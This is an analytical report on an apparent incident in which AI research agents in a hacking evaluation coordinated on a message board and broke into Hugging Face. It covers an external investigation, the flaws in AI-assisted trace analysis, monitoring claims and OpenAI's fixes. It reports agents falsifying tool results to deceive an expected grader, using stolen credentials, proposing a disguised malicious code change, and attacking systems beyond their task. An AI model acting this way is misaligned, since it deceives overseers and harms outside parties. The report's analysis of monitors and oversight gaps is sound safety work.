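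OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times to test the method, and the estimates were mostly accurate. They are good enough for graphing activity by hour but less reliable for deciding which of two agents made a discovery first. One falsified entry seemed to predate the message board, and the investigators think this was an error in the timing, the order of the trace or the detection. Recording a timestamp for each step would have avoided the problem with almost no extra effort.

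### Traces that the agents had falsified

At least 96 traces, or about 7%, contained a tool call that the agent had falsified so that the trace misrepresented what had happened. The agents' reasoning shows that they did this to deceive a grader. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to read their traces and reject any answer that they had obtained in an unintended way, but OpenAI ran no such grader.

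The falsified entries that the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed one word printed another. The investigators found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting earlier parts of its trace. But 96 is a minimum, because better falsifications would be harder to detect and the search that produced the figure missed a falsified tool call by the agent that had started the board. Their first search for deception had missed the falsified tool calls.

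OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the traces it gave Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI's statement could still be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, but Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader would have used traces like theirs. They wrote this before seeing OpenAI's report, so they could not address the discrepancy.

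In these traces, the agents' stated reasoning was sometimes better evidence than the tool results, which engineers usually trust more. Agents discussed the falsification openly in their chains of thought, and a search found no sign that they had manipulated that text to fool the grader. The tool results passed through a machine that some agents had broken into. Hash chaining would not have helped, because the entries were false before they were logged. A record kept by a separate service that received the command could have exposed the falsification.

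### AI analysts and their mistakes

Three people could not read 1,300 traces of that length in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. They had the model search all the traces for one kind of behaviour at a time, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and rate each example from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of others, then wrote a summary. The investigators checked some of the underlying passages themselves.

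The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of the twelve searches. They caught some errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. Such mistakes are not surprising, because models often name the wrong step in far shorter traces.

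A less obvious problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one trace, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the board had approved it. The investigators saw no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but are not confident they would have noticed.

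They think they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI, which is surely right. Their findings on the coverage of the traces and the estimated times are fairly solid, because they checked both against independent records. The descriptions of motives and anecdotes are much less firm, because they depend more on the model's judgement.

Claims that something rarely happened depend on how many cases a search misses. One search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. The true number may be higher, because the search for falsified entries missed known cases. Investigators could estimate how many cases a search misses by planting known examples, as operators can do to test a monitor. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for its own AI analysis either.

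### Impossible tasks, long runs and the right denominator

OpenAI's explanation of why the agents behaved as they did relies on a comparison with all the tasks in the test:

| | All tasks | Share of all tasks | Share of tasks discussed on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model had ever solved it | 198 | 22% | 93% |
| A model had solved it at least once | 700 | 78% | 7% |

Unsolved tasks made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed. If the agents had discussed 100 different tasks, 93 would have been among the 198 unsolved ones (47% of them) and seven among the other 700 (1%). This is a very strong association, and the agents' messages support it, since many were about tasks that seemed impossible.

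A target that was never solved is not necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents can sometimes get the right answer in another way, which may explain why this estimate is higher than the 22% of targets that were never solved.

Agents also used the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. OpenAI set these limits, which makes the comparison better than one between agents that chose how long to work. But agents have more opportunities to come across the board in a longer run. OpenAI would need the rate per step to show whether longer reasoning makes an agent more likely to break the rules at a given step.

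The share of agents that joined the attack also depends on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Of the roughly 1,200 that used the board during the period, about 58% did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few percent of all agents in the test took part. The first figure is the most useful for judging how persuasive the board was, and the last for estimating how many runs in a similar test might go wrong.

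Wijk and colleagues had traces only from agents that found the board, so they could not compare those agents with others that had equally difficult tasks but never found it. That comparison would have helped separate the effect of the board from the effect of the tasks. OpenAI also ran the agents that never found the board, so it may be able to make the comparison.

An alarm on the overall rate of a behaviour can also miss a change in its severity. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from a training run that had contributed to the research model. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply.

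OpenAI also built a new test of how often agents attack systems outside their task, and ran the models with the scaffold and system prompt from its coding product instead of the simpler prompts it uses for research. In preliminary experiments, the rate of these attacks could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. Because OpenAI varied the conditions, this is stronger evidence of a cause than the association with unsolved tasks. But it changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so the result does not show which one mattered. OpenAI also does not report the number of runs.

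### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitor it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The monitor uses AI models to check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around security.

The claim is plausible because agents wrote plainly about cheating during the more than two days between the first messages on the new board and the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data. Later, one agent noted that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A monitor that read this text would have had many chances to react.

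But OpenAI writes that it improved its detection of this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight", so the incident is a poor test of how the monitor would handle new kinds of behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because OpenAI's safeguards were outside their investigation's scope.

The report also gives no rate of false alarms. Suppose a test launches 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alarm in 1% of harmless runs. Staff would receive about 200 false pages. At half an hour each, investigating them would take 100 hours, and staff would soon start to treat the alarms as routine. Hacking tests are especially hard to monitor, because much of the behaviour they require would be suspicious anywhere else.

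Even alerting staff a day ahead would have been too late to prevent some of the damage. Agents had reached the internet by 8 July, and on 9 July they broke into the sandbox they later used as a base. OpenAI does not say when the monitor would have raised its first alarm, so it is unclear whether staff could have prevented this earlier damage as well.

The strongest reason to doubt this claim is that people had already received warnings. The alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, led responders to the message board, but the run continued. An earlier page would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the agents. The claim is therefore more convincing if it covers both the monitor and OpenAI's new rules on who must act, rather than the monitor alone.

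The monitor also depends on models continuing to write readable reasoning. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. If OpenAI adopted it widely, a monitor that would have worked in July could miss similar behaviour later.

OpenAI could make a stronger case by testing the monitor on a mix of ordinary runs and incidents that the monitor's developers have not seen, and publishing how many incidents it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

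### What outsiders were allowed to examine

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues unusual access. They read over a thousand traces that OpenAI said were unredacted and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment apart from the credits. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. Their report would have been much weaker if OpenAI had ended the investigation after the first visit, as originally planned.

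OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Those dates left out the May warnings and the 19 July attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also left out OpenAI's response and planned repairs. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They saw only one trace from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the package server.

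OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

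Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, objects that AI companies largely decide how to disclose incidents and what outside researchers see. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info* quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who says OpenAI's report is evidence against self-monitoring. Both were arguing for new laws, but the limits of this investigation support them on one point, because the outside researchers explained in detail how the agents behaved, while the question of why people did not stop them was left to the company.

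### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the evaluation and removed the package server from the environment where its research agents run. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It then tightened the network limits on research agents and began adding sensors to the machines they run on.

The changes to monitoring and response address the earlier failures more directly:

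- **Coverage.** OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation of its frontier models. It aims to cover every case where a model can use tools.
- **Speed.** Its goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor finds something concerning. The most severe alarms page someone at any hour.
- **The default decision.** If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
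- **Escalation.** OpenAI is defining which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop a run.

The change to the default decision is probably the most important one. On 27 June the run could continue without anyone proving it was safe, but under the new rule, uncertainty about its safety would have been a reason to pause it. The escalation rules should also make it less likely that one team knows about a message board while the leaders responding to a related incident do not.

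Several of these measures were still plans in August. OpenAI was developing tools to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, and a way to end them automatically if the people paged did not respond within a short time. An automatic stop of this kind would not have helped on 27 June, because staff did respond and advised that the run could continue.
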